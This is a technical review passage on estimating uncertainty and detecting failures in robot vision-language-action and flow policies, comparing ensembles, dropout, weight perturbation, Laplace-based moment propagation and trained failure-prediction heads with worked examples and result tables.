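Pretraining a large policy several times would take too much compute, so Römer and colleagues fine-tune one pretrained model several times, using the same demonstrations in a different order for each run. Unlike the members of a standard deep ensemble, these policies all start from the same weights, so they can inherit the same mistakes.

Suppose the base model's image features barely distinguish an upright mug from one lying on its side. If fine-tuning doesn't change this, both ensemble members will reach for a mug on its side as if it were upright. The robot will miss, but VFD will be low because the members' velocities agree.

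Römer and colleagues argue that their ensembles do not collapse to a single solution, because VFD still correlates well with success when an ensemble has only two members. The correlation shows that the members differ more on tasks with few or no demonstrations. It is weaker evidence about mistakes inherited from the base model, because all members would share them, however many there are. Keller and colleagues cite several studies in which ensemble members often converged to similar functions.

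Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues tested more independent members, using pairs of small flow policies trained separately on three simulated tasks: lifting an object, moving a can, and placing a square nut on a peg. They then moved the gripper, and in two tasks also the object, away from the usual starting positions. VFD detected failures with a balanced accuracy of 83.1%, compared with 77.2% when computed from copies of one policy that differed only in the last layer. Most of the gap came from the nut task, where the accuracy was 82.2% with separate policies and 69.8% with the copies.

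This suggests that ensemble members lose useful disagreement when they share nearly all their weights. Repeated fine-tuning lies between these two cases, since it can change every layer but each run starts from the same model. A direct test would compare policies fine-tuned from one base model with policies pretrained separately, on scenes the base model is known to misinterpret.

DECU had a balanced accuracy of 82.5% with the same separately trained pairs, and it beat VFD on two of the three tasks. Its poor results on LIBERO-Long therefore don't generalize to every policy. This experiment used chunks of 16 actions instead of 50, which may have kept some distances below the level at which DECU stops rising.

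Ensemble members can share most of their weights and still disagree in useful ways. In the image generator that Berry and colleagues used, the five members shared a pretrained network and trained only their own class embeddings, about 512,000 parameters instead of 456 million. They still disagreed more, on average, on classes with few training images. However, each member also trained on its own random selection of images from those classes, so the disagreement may not have come from the weights alone. In the robot ensembles, all members trained on the same demonstrations.

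## What takes the place of Monte Carlo dropout in a pretrained policy?

Monte Carlo dropout produces many slightly different networks from one set of weights, so it would not require training a second policy. But those networks behave sensibly only if the policy was trained with some of its units switched off, and many pretrained policies were not. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, give this as an obstacle to using dropout on VLAs.

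Suppose a network trained without dropout produces an output of 1 by adding 10 from one unit and −9 from another. Switching off the second unit changes the output to 10, even for a scene that appeared thousands of times in the training data. The resulting spread across dropout samples comes from how the network computes the output rather than from a lack of training data. Training with dropout discourages this dependence between units because the network has to give good outputs whichever units are switched off.

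Engineers can still add dropout to a network after training. *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2019) proposes choosing the dropout rate at which the predicted means and variances best fit known answers. Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the useful range of rates is narrow, because the prediction error grows quickly as the rate rises and the outputs barely vary at very low rates. They therefore use a low rate and multiply every variance by one constant, the average ratio of squared error to variance. With this correction, added dropout was competitive with ordinary Monte Carlo dropout on tabular data and on counting people in crowd photographs.

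The constant does not change how a given set of variances ranks the inputs, so its main benefit for abstention is making low dropout rates usable. It is unknown whether the ranking would be any good on a robot policy. Römer and colleagues list test-time dropout among the methods that need no retraining but did not test it, and there appears to be no published test of Monte Carlo dropout on a current VLA.

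### Robot policies trained with dropout

Earlier robot policies were small enough to train with dropout from the start. *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control* (2018) learned the level of dropout uncertainty at which to switch control, and *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning* (2019) handed control to an expert when the network was uncertain.

*Introspective Visuomotor Control* (Hung, Sun and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea in more detail on a simulated robot arm. Its network turned camera images into gripper movements and used concrete dropout, a version of dropout that learns the dropout rate during training. At every time step, the robot sampled 50 actions, executed their mean and used their spread as its measure of uncertainty.

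The raw spread was misleading because the robot slows down as it approaches an object. Its commands become small, so their variance also shrinks, just when precision matters. Hung and colleagues therefore split each command into a speed and a direction, and weighted each before measuring the spread. They also summed the uncertainty over 20 time steps, or 0.8 seconds, to smooth out brief peaks.

Across 800 test scenes, the success rate fell as an episode's highest uncertainty rose. When the uncertainty crossed a threshold, the robot could move its arm back to the position where uncertainty had been lowest in the last 20 steps, then choose actions that a second small network predicted would keep it low. The table gives success rates on 100 new scenes per task.

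| Policy | Pushing a cube | Picking up and placing a cube | Reaching a target with a stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Dropout network, no recovery | 53% | 69% | 79% |
| Random movement after an alarm | 60% | 74% | 82% |
| Move to a random position after an alarm | 58% | 76% | 83% |
| Return to low uncertainty after an alarm | 62% | 82% | 85% |

On the placing task, nine of the 22 percentage points gained came from switching to the dropout network, without using its uncertainty. Compared with that network alone, random movement after an alarm added five points, while the more careful recovery added 13. With 100 scenes, a difference of five points could easily be chance. Hung and colleagues did not test recovery at random moments, so part of the gain may come from moving a stuck robot, regardless of when the movement happens.

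Sampling was fairly fast because only the last few layers contained dropout, so the image encoder ran once. A decision took about 0.1 seconds instead of 0.03. Dropout also remains an option for policies trained from scratch. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) builds it into small driving policies, but runs its five sampling passes only during training, to decide which situations to practice.

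### Random changes to the weights

Lee and Har replace dropout with small random changes to the weights of a finished policy. Their method, perturbation-based failure detection (PFD), needs no training. It changes a weight matrix W with d_in inputs as follows:

$$W^{(k)} = W + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\,A^{(k)}\left(B^{(k)}\right)^{\top}$$

A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. σ sets the strength of the change, and dividing by √d_in keeps that strength from growing with the width of the layer. Narrow matrices save memory. For a square matrix with 2,048 rows, a full random change needs 4.2 million numbers, while two 64-column matrices need about 262,000 in total.

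In π0.5, the flow policy used for the main tests, PFD changes one matrix in every layer of the vision-language model except the first. It doesn't change the part that generates actions, because the aim is to measure uncertainty about what the robot sees and what it should do. The original policy and four changed copies each produce an action chunk. The score is the variance across these five chunks, averaged over all the numbers in a chunk and over the last five decisions. The robot always executes the original policy's actions.

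Each copy keeps the same random change for the whole episode, so it acts as a single alternative policy. This also keeps the score from jumping between decisions just because PFD has drawn new copies.

All copies also start from the same noise, so if the changed weights have no effect, the copies take the same route even when two routes are good. As with an ensemble, a small difference between copies can still send them down different routes and produce a large variance. Velocity-field disagreement (VFD), the ensemble score that compares velocities at the same partly formed action, avoids this problem. Römer and colleagues also tried VFD with randomly changed weights in place of a second trained policy, and balanced accuracy fell only from 70% to 68%.

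### PFD on altered scenes and a real robot

Lee and Har tested PFD on 6,000 episodes, 500 from each of 12 altered LIBERO-PRO suites. They compared it with the variance of five sampled chunks, action-chunk entropy (ACE) on the same five chunks, and random network distillation, which measures how unfamiliar the policy's internal features are. The first four numeric columns are AUROCs.

| Score | Objects moved | Surroundings changed | Objects look different | All suites | Balanced accuracy |
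|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFD | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.866 | 76% |
| ACE | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.843 | 71% |
| Repeated sampling | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.814 | 71% |
| Random network distillation | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.736 | 63% |

PFD had a higher AUROC than repeated sampling on all 12 suites. Since the two scores use the same formula and the same number of chunks, this is good evidence that changing the weights provides information that changing the noise does not. In one episode that Lee and Har illustrate, the robot put a bowl where the plate had stood in the demonstrations, although the plate had moved. PFD raised an alarm before the robot failed. The same kind of memorized movement makes sampling scores misleading in the mug example.

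PFD's lead over ACE is less convincing, because each had the higher AUROC on six suites. PFD was better on all three versions of the Object suite, and ACE was better on all three versions of LIBERO-Long. Five samples are also very few for estimating an entropy, so ACE might have done better with more samples.

PFD also works with fewer copies. With the original policy and one changed copy, its AUROC was 0.852, compared with 0.806 for two ordinary samples. However, each copy takes more compute than a sample, because PFD changes the weights of the large vision-language model and has to run it again for every copy, while repeated samples can share one pass through it.

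Choosing σ is harder than the formula suggests. On ordinary LIBERO-Long scenes, the best value was 0.6 for π0.5 and 0.05 for OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that predicts continuous actions directly. PFD can score OpenVLA-OFT even though the policy has no starting noise and so always gives the same action for the same input. But the right σ also changed when Lee and Har fine-tuned π0.5 for a real robot arm:

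| σ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the real robot | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

At a value of 0.3, half the best value in simulation, the PFD score was no better than chance. Lee and Har found that 0.1 worked better by comparing 20 successful episodes with 10 failed ones. So although PFD needs no training, in practice it needs some recorded failures, unlike methods such as random network distillation.

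In the real-robot test, the policy had learned to put a green cup in a box and had to do the same with a black cup. It succeeded in 30 of 50 trials. Random network distillation had the highest AUROC, 0.948, followed by PFD at 0.862, repeated sampling at 0.803 and ACE at 0.716. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliarity is a better sign of failure when a robot does one task in a nearly constant setting. Random network distillation might therefore suit a single-task robot better, and it is also faster because it needs no changed copies of the policy.

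### Which weights does the training data determine?

PFD's random weight changes do not depend on the training data, so PFD measures how sensitive an action is to the weights. Epistemic uncertainty concerns only the changes that the training data would still allow. The Laplace approximation estimates which changes those are by treating the trained weights as the center of a normal distribution and deriving its spread from the curvature of the training loss. The spread is narrow for a weight if changing it raises the loss steeply, and wide if the loss stays flat, because many other values would then fit the data about as well.

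A large policy has far too many weights for a full calculation, so engineers usually restrict it to the last layer. In many flow policies, this layer multiplies a vector of features φ by a matrix of weights to get the velocity. The uncertainty of each number in the velocity is then, up to a constant,

$$\gamma^2 = \phi^{\top}\left(\sum_{n}\phi_n\phi_n^{\top} + \lambda I\right)^{-1}\phi$$

where the sum runs over the training examples and λ is a small constant that represents the preference for small weights.

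Suppose one feature was active, with a value of 1, in 10,000 training examples, another was active with the same value in only four, and the two were never active together. With λ = 1, a scene that activates only the common feature has a variance of 1/10,001, and a scene that activates only the rare one has a variance of 1/5. Random changes of equal size to both weights would give the two scenes the same spread.

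The calculation takes one pass over the training data and does not change the policy. For π0.5, Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues needed 21 minutes on one data-center GPU and 4 megabytes of storage, compared with 7.2 gigabytes for the policy. But the calculation requires suitable training data, which someone who downloads a finished policy may not have.

A last layer can capture only the uncertainty that remains in its features. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues gave π0.5 the same scenes with increasingly vague instructions, such as "Put away cans" instead of a request to put the small canned tuna in the grey bin. The policy succeeded less often, but the uncertainty hardly changed, apparently because the last layer retains only the information used to compute a velocity. They then widened the layer by appending the policy's own encodings of the images and the instruction. The added weights are centered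 on zero, so they leave the actions unchanged, but their variance adds to the uncertainty. With the wider layer, nearly every score they tried rose as the instructions became vaguer.

*Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises a different objection, that a Laplace approximation based on the usual diffusion loss ignores how well the policy performs. That loss measures how well the network reproduces its training data, so the paper replaces it with one tied to the policy's decisions. A policy that only imitates demonstrations has no such alternative loss, so the approximation describes the networks that would imitate about equally well, whether or not they would succeed at the task.

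### Why BayesDiff's uncertainty vanishes

The Laplace approximation gives the uncertainty of a velocity, but the robot executes an action, which the policy builds up over several steps. One could estimate the action's uncertainty by drawing many sets of last-layer weights and generating a complete action with each. BayesDiff, a 2024 method for image generators, was designed to avoid this repeated generation by carrying a mean and a variance through the steps of a single generation. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the variance it computes shrinks toward zero as the number of steps grows.

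As the simplest case, suppose the action is a single number, the starting noise is fixed, and the velocity is a constant that depends only on the weights and has variance v. The policy takes T steps, each covering 1/T of the flow time.

If one set of weights generates the whole action, the velocity u is the same at every step. The steps add up to u, so the variance of the finished action is v. If each step uses a fresh draw of the weights, the action moves by the average of T independent velocities, and the variance is

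$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}u_i\right)=\frac{v}{T}$$

A real policy keeps the same weights throughout an action, so v is correct. BayesDiff treats the weights as independent of the partly formed action they produced, which is equivalent to drawing new weights at every step. If v corresponds to a standard deviation of 2 centimeters, BayesDiff gives 0.63 centimeters with ten steps and 0.2 centimeters with 100. Ordinary dropout could cause the same error in a flow policy, because a standard dropout layer picks new units each time the network runs. To avoid this, an engineer would have to keep the same units switched off for the whole generation.

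BayesDiff also ranks scenes wrongly, which lowering the abstention threshold can't fix. It could fix a score that was too small by the same factor everywhere. Suppose a change in the weights pushes the action to the right at every step in scene A, but in scene B pushes it right for the first half of the steps and left for the second half. The pushes add up in A and cancel in B, so only A's action is uncertain. With independent draws, BayesDiff assigns both scenes the same variance, v/T.

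Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues measured this on three simulated tasks. They generated actions with 6,000 draws of the weights and picked the ten most and ten least uncertain observations in each task. BayesDiff put at most 40% of these observations in the correct group, and its ranking changed with the number of steps.

### Coherent Moment Propagation

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues repair the calculation by tracking one more quantity, the covariance between the weights and the partly formed action. They call the method Coherent Moment Propagation (CoMP). For a single weight with variance Σ and a one-number action, it updates the covariance C and the action's variance P at each step:

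$$C_{i+1}=a\,C_i+b\,\Sigma \qquad\qquad P_{i+1}=a^2P_i+2ab\,C_i+b^2\,\Sigma$$

Here a is how much a small change in the partly formed action changes the next one, and b is how much a small change in the weight changes it. Both can differ from step to step. The term with C accounts for the tendency of a weight that has already pushed the action to the right to probably do so again. Without that term, the variance collapses, as it does in BayesDiff.

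When the velocity is constant, the weight equals the velocity, so Σ = v, a = 1 and b = 1/T. The calculation for four steps follows.

| After step | Covariance C | Variance P | P without the covariance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v/4 | v/16 | v/16 |
| 2 | v/2 | 4v/16 | 2v/16 |
| 3 | 3v/4 | 9v/16 | 3v/16 |
| 4 | v | v | v/4 |

CoMP ends at v for any number of steps. A real chunk has many numbers, so C and P become matrices, and the sensitivity a has to come from the network. CoMP-EKF calculates derivatives along a single path. CoMP-UKF sends a set of nearby partly formed actions through the network and tracks where they go, which also captures some of the curvature that derivatives miss. The names refer to the extended and unscented Kalman filters, standard tools for tracking uncertain quantities over time.

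On the three simulated tasks, both versions matched the total variance from the 6,000 draws to within 0.2%, while BayesDiff found only 6% to 23% of it. CoMP put 77% to 93% of the observations in the correct group. These figures show that CoMP accurately computes the consequences of the Laplace approximation, but they don't measure whether those consequences predict failure.

### Does CoMP detect failures?

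Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues tested failure detection with small flow policies on the same three tasks, with altered starting positions, and with π0.5 on nine LIBERO tasks that it had not trained on and completed 30% to 70% of the time. They set thresholds from 20 successful episodes per task. All methods in the table use the Laplace approximation, with either the original last layer or the widened one. GU measures the variance of finished actions. Both VFD and GU compare policies with different draws of the last-layer weights instead of separately trained policies. The table shows balanced accuracies.

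| Score | Three small tasks, original layer | Three small tasks, widened layer | LIBERO, original layer | LIBERO, widened layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesDiff | 65% | 74% | 63% | 66% |
| GU | 74% | 73% | 77% | 74% |
| VFD | 77% | 77% | 76% | 61% |
| CoMP-EKF | 74% | 76% | 69% | 68% |
| CoMP-UKF | 77% | 77% | 78% | 79% |

Restoring the covariance clearly helps, since both versions of CoMP beat BayesDiff in every column. CoMP's advantage over simpler methods is small. On the small tasks, CoMP-UKF matched VFD, and on LIBERO its best result was about two points above GU's best. Widening the last layer had mixed effects on failure detection, and it lowered VFD's score on LIBERO by 14 points.

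A more direct check compared CoMP-UKF with drawing 141 samples of the weights and generating a complete action with each. Both methods use the same number of network evaluations at each step. On LIBERO, sampling the weights gave a balanced accuracy of 76%, three points below CoMP-UKF. This is a little odd, because CoMP approximates the spread that sampling measures directly. Some of the gap may come from random error in estimating a covariance from 141 samples.

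CoMP is slow to compute. CoMP-UKF took 1.85 seconds per decision with π0.5, while the five actions the robot executed per decision last about a quarter of a second in LIBERO. At each step, CoMP-UKF needs two network evaluations for every number in the chunk, plus one. With SmolVLA, whose chunks have 350 numbers instead of 70, it took 3.4 seconds, and CoMP-EKF took 11. Every Laplace-based score took at least half a second. CoMP is therefore better suited to decisions made before the robot moves, such as whether to attempt a task or which demonstrations to collect next.

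Nobody seems to have compared CoMP and PFD on the same episodes. Both search only the neighborhood of one trained network, which may be why CoMP fell short of the 83% that pairs of separately trained policies reached on the three small tasks.

### Scores that stop at the features

The Laplace variance is high when a scene's features are unlike those in training, so one can measure that difference directly and skip the generation steps. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance of the last-layer features from their training average, relative to how much they normally vary in that direction. The paper describes this as closely related to a last-layer Laplace approximation. Because the features also depend on the starting noise, the method uses the same noise sample for every scene. The score takes one extra pass, which can run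 while the policy generates its action.

They combined this distance with a check that the overlapping parts of successive chunks agree, and tested both on six real-robot tasks with about 80 episodes each. Performance varied widely by task. On a precise task with blocks, using π0.5, the distance had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.73 and the consistency check had 0.95, where 1 means every failure ranks above every success. On a long task with a drawer, using another policy, X-VLA, the distance had 0.90 and the consistency check 0.83. Raising an alarm when either score was high gave 0.81 on the blocks task and 0.91 on the drawer task, so the combination did better than the weaker score on both.

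Keller and colleagues go further and give up on sampling weights altogether. They argue that the spread of networks drawn by dropout or a Laplace approximation can follow noise in the data more closely than a lack of data. Their score compares a scene's features z with the stored features Z of up to about 10,000 training observations:

$$u(z)=1-k(z,Z)\,\left(K+\lambda I\right)^{-1}k(Z,z), \qquad k(z,z')=\exp\left(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

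The function k is 1 for identical features and falls toward zero as they move apart. The length ℓ sets how quickly it falls, and K contains the value of k for every pair of training observations. With one stored observation and a very small λ, the score is about 0 for the same scene, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and almost 1 at a distance of 3ℓ.

If k were the dot product of the two feature vectors, the same calculation would give the last-layer Laplace variance, up to a constant. That variance is low for any scene that activates the features only weakly, even an unfamiliar one. The score by Keller and colleagues instead rises in every direction away from the training data. It was also up to about 50 times faster to compute than the scores from an ensemble of two. Separate scores for the camera images, the instruction and the robot's own position can indicate which of them is unfamiliar. This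 would help an operator decide what to do after the robot abstains.

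## Can a rejector head be trained for a robot policy?

A score based on distance from the training data measures how unfamiliar a scene is, but a robot can succeed in unfamiliar scenes and fail in familiar ones. A rejector head could learn to separate success from failure directly, because its output is whether to accept the policy's behavior.

An engineer could follow SelectiveNet and train a rejector head together with the policy, with a target for coverage. Or the engineer could finish the policy, freeze it, run it many times, and fit a small head to the successes and failures. All the rejector heads in the robot studies discussed here use the second method.

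### What goes wrong in SelectiveNet's objective

SelectiveNet's head lowers its loss by rejecting the examples on which the main network has a high loss. For a flow policy, the obvious loss is the flow-matching loss, the squared difference between the predicted velocity v and the direction A − ε from the noise to the demonstrated action. Let v* be the average of these directions over all demonstrations that could have led to the same partly formed action in the same scene. The expected loss then has two parts:

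$$\mathbb{E}\|v-(A-\varepsilon)\|^2=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|v-v^*\|^2}_{\text{the policy's error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|(A-\varepsilon)-v^*\|^2}_{\text{variation among demonstrations}}$$

A perfect policy has v = v*, which removes only the first part. The second stays high wherever demonstrators made different choices.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose the action is a single position, measured in units of 10 centimeters, and the starting noise has a standard deviation of one unit. If the demonstrated positions follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a perfect policy has an average loss of πσ/2 over all flow times. A policy that aims a distance D to one side has an additional loss of πD²/(4σ). The table compares three scenes in which the demonstrated positions scatter by 1 centimeter around each route or target.

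| Scene | What the policy does | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a handle | Matches the demonstrations | 0.16 |
| Grasping a different handle | Aims 3 cm to one side | 0.86 |
| Passing a mug 10 cm to the left or right | Matches the demonstrations | 1.17 |

If the three scenes are equally common and the target coverage is two thirds, the head minimizes its training loss by rejecting the mug, where the policy is perfect, and accepting the misplaced grasp. It learns to reject scenes where demonstrators choose different actions, rather than scenes where the policy is wrong. A tokenized policy trained with cross-entropy has the same problem, because when demonstrators split evenly between two bins, even a perfect policy has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

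The objective is sound when squared error is what matters. This was the case when SelectiveNet predicted the strength of concrete, so it was correct to reject inputs with a high expected squared error. A robot's user, however, cares about whether the task succeeds rather than about the squared error.

One could use success and failure as the loss instead, but ordinary demonstrations contain only successes. An engineer would have to run the half-trained policy to collect failures, and each later update to the policy would make those labels less accurate. Collecting the labels once from a finished policy is much simpler.

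### Learning a variance for the velocity field

Another idea is to remove the variation among demonstrations from the loss. *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance* (Lao Beyer and Karaman, 2026) does this for image generators. Its method, UA-Flow, trains the network to output a variance σ² alongside each component of the velocity. UA-Flow has no accept-or-reject output or coverage target, but an engineer could put a threshold on the variance.

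With the usual loss for learning a variance, as in deep ensembles for regression, σ² would grow to match the whole squared error, including the variation among demonstrations. UA-Flow therefore adds a correction. For one number in the velocity, the loss is

$$\frac{\left(v-(A-\varepsilon)\right)^2+\hat v^2-(A-\varepsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma$$

where v̂ is an estimate of the average velocity v*. Take the mug scene at the very start of generation, with a noise value of 0. The two routes give target velocities of 1 and −1, so the average is 0, and a perfect network predicts 0. Its plain squared error is 1 for either route. With the correction, it becomes 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the choice of route no longer raises the variance.

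This works only if v̂ is accurate. UA-Flow estimates v̂ from the other examples in the training batch, weighting each example by how likely it is to have produced the partly formed image. Lao Beyer and Karaman found that the correction matters most early in generation, and that larger batches improve the estimate.

The estimate would be harder to make for a robot, because it should average only over demonstrations of the same scene, and a batch will rarely contain two demonstrations with the same camera images. If the batch contains only one demonstration of a scene, v̂ equals the target velocity and the correction is zero, so the variance again includes the demonstrators' choices.

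UA-Flow also has trouble turning the velocity's variance into a variance for the finished output. At each of T steps, it adds (σ/T)² plus a term for how the velocity responds to earlier changes. If the velocity doesn't respond to them and σ is constant, the final variance is σ²/T, which shrinks toward zero as T grows. BayesDiff has the same weakness. With a fixed number of steps, the score may still rank outputs well. On images, discarding the most uncertain samples improved quality more than earlier methods did, but Lao Beyer and Karaman did not test it on robot actions.

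### SAFE

The failure detector in *SAFE* is the standard example of a head trained on top of an already trained policy. It takes the features from the policy's last hidden layer, which the network then converts into token probabilities or a velocity. The policy produces many feature vectors per action chunk, one for each token or for each action and flow step, so *SAFE* combines them into one, for instance by averaging.

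SAFE's head has one or two layers. One version scores each time step separately and adds up the scores as the episode continues. The other is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information forward from earlier steps. Both train in less than a minute. Each training episode has a single label, success or failure, which SAFE copies to every time step, so nobody has to mark when a failure began.

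The main test used tasks that the head had not trained on. On LIBERO-Long, three of the ten tasks were held out at random. SimplerEnv, a simulator modeled on scenes from real robot datasets, had one held-out task for each of two robots. These are the AUROCs on the unseen tasks:

| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, separate steps | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
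| SAFE, LSTM | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Variance of ten sampled actions | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| STAC, ten samples | – | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.54 | 0.69 | – | – |

SAFE clearly beat the token scores on the two policies that have them. Its results were closer to those of sampling, which did slightly better on two of the four policies. But drawing ten samples made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower, while SAFE added less than a millisecond.

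The nearest-neighbor score uses the same features and labeled episodes as SAFE, but no trained network. It measures how much closer a scene's features are to those from failed episodes than to those from successful ones. SAFE beat it by about four points on average, but almost all of that lead came from SimplerEnv, where results varied widely with the choice of held-out task. Much of SAFE's success may therefore come from having examples of failure rather than from the trained head.

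On a real robot arm with 13 tasks, the version with separate steps had an AUROC of 0.87 on tasks it was trained on but only 0.64 on unseen ones. The best baseline, another nearest-neighbor distance, had 0.60 on the unseen tasks. In the simulated tests with π0-FAST, many failures looked alike because the arm moved into strange positions outside the camera's view. Failures on the real robot were more varied, which may be why the head transferred less well.

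### Fault, task or elapsed time?

A head that predicts outcomes may have learned a shortcut instead of how to recognize a fault. The simplest shortcut is to count time steps. LIBERO ends successful episodes early and lets failed ones run to the time limit, so a step count alone would perfectly separate successes from failures if complete episodes were scored. To prevent this, *SAFE* cuts off every episode of a task at the length of the shortest one before computing the AUROC.

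On the real robot and in SimplerEnv, every episode of a task ran for the same time, even after the robot had succeeded. A head therefore cannot infer success from elapsed time, but it can take another shortcut by detecting at the end of the episode that the ball is already in the bowl. This is easier than predicting whether the ball will get there.

The head can also learn which tasks or starting scenes are hard. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step, before the robot could have made a visible mistake. Such an alarm can be useful for deciding whether to attempt a task, but it is not evidence that the head can tell a good grasp from a bad one.

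### Why the best score is the policy's value function

To see why the best forecast is the value function, as Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove, suppose that 70% of episodes succeed after the robot reaches a certain point. If the head always outputs f at that point, its expected squared error is

$$0.7(1-f)^2+0.3f^2=(f-0.7)^2+0.21$$

The best output is 0.7, the probability of success from that point. The remaining expected squared error of 0.21 comes from uncertainty about the outcome that no forecast can remove.

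If success earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, this probability is also the policy's expected future reward, which is called its value. The value depends on the policy, since a better policy might succeed 95% of the time from the same point. An engineer who updates the policy therefore has to refit the head.

The value at one step is also the average of the values that can follow it. If the robot is equally likely to get a firm grip (value 0.9) or a loose one (value 0.5), the value before the grasp is 0.7. Temporal-difference learning can therefore train each prediction to match the next one instead of the final outcome.

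With SAFE's features, temporal-difference learning improved the LSTM head but worsened the head that scores each step separately. For π0 on unseen LIBERO tasks, it raised the LSTM's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.83 and lowered its Brier score from 0.172 to 0.097. A constant forecast of 85%, about π0's success rate, would have a Brier score of 0.13, so the original LSTM did worse than the constant forecast and the new one did better. The other head's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.72 on the same tasks. On the real robot, AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.68 for the LSTM and fell from 0.59 to 0.51 for the other head.

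One possible explanation is that a value depends on the episode's history. An LSTM can retain the information that the gripper slipped earlier, but a head that takes only one time step as input can't, so the next prediction is a noisier target for it.

### Finding the moment of failure

SAFE's copied labels mark even the good early steps of a failed episode as failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* replaces them with two comparisons.

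The method compares the highest score in a failed episode, s_f, with the highest score in a successful one, s_s. The loss is max(0, m − s_f + s_s), where m is the desired gap. With m = 1, s_f = 0.7 and s_s = 0.4, the loss is 0.7. Only the highest-scoring moment of each episode affects the loss, so the head can give low scores to the normal part of a failed episode.

The other comparison is within the failed episode. The method finds the step where the score rises most sharply, treats it as the start of the failure, and trains the head to make the average score after that step higher than the average before it. This is useful only once the head can roughly recognize failure. Used alone, it gave a balanced accuracy of about 60% for π0, compared with 86% for the first comparison and 89% for both together.

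These are the balanced accuracies on unseen tasks:

| Policy and tasks | SAFE, separate steps | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long | 78% | 83% |
| π0, LIBERO-Long | 80% | 89% |
| π0.5, VLABench | 64% | 71% |
| π0.5, real robot with cubes | 80% | 91% |
| π0.5, real robot in a toy kitchen | 88% | 97% |

If failed episodes last longer, a head that only tracks elapsed time could still separate them from successful ones by raising its score once an episode outlasts the longest success. The timing of the alarms suggests that the head does more than this, because they came close to the points that a vision-language model labeled, from video, as the start of the failures.

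More detailed labels may help further. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) introduces a recurrent head called VLA-TuG and an annotated dataset of failures. Focusing training on the part of an episode before the failure improved early detection. On unseen tasks, VLA-TuG's overall early-detection score was up to 30% better than the strongest trained baseline's. It also predicts the kind of failure, which could help a robot choose between trying again and calling a person.

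### Altered scenes and new tasks

Clutter or a reworded instruction can change a policy's hidden features enough to make both the head and its alarm threshold unreliable. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) address this by adding altered episodes to the data. They place extra objects in the scene, rephrase the instruction, or both, then run the policy again and record whether it succeeds. They use some of these episodes to train SAFE's head and others to set its threshold.

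The performance measure is F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures that are flagged. The table shows its average over nine alarm settings.

| Detector | π0, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation | π0, real robot | π0-FAST, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always raises an alarm | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

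SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four settings. But on the real robot with π0, most test episodes failed, so a detector that always raises an alarm had a much higher F1 than either method. The altered episodes clearly improved the head there, but not enough to make it useful across the range of settings. Rajaprakash and colleagues also warn that the head may still fail under changes that the altered episodes did not include.

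Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, argue that hidden features mix the appearance of the scene with the behavior of the policy, so a small head trained on them learns to recognize its training tasks. ActProbe instead computes two numbers from each action chunk: how much it differs from the previous chunk where the two overlap, and how large its movements are. An LSTM combines these with the elapsed time and an encoding of the instruction. ActProbe needs no access to the policy's internals and takes about 3 milliseconds.

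The table gives AUROCs for unseen tasks, computed from only the first quarter of each episode. GR00T is another VLA, and RoboCasa is a set of simulated kitchen tasks.

| Score | π0, LIBERO-Long | OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long | GR00T, RoboCasa | π0.5, RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| SAFE, separate steps | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
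| STAC, one sample | 0.65 | – | 0.74 | 0.66 |

On tasks the heads had trained on, ActProbe's advantage over SAFE was smaller, and SAFE was better for OpenVLA and π0.5. This fits the idea that hidden features help a head memorize tasks. The single-sample version of STAC, which only compares successive chunks and has no trained head, also beat SAFE on unseen tasks for π0 and GR00T.

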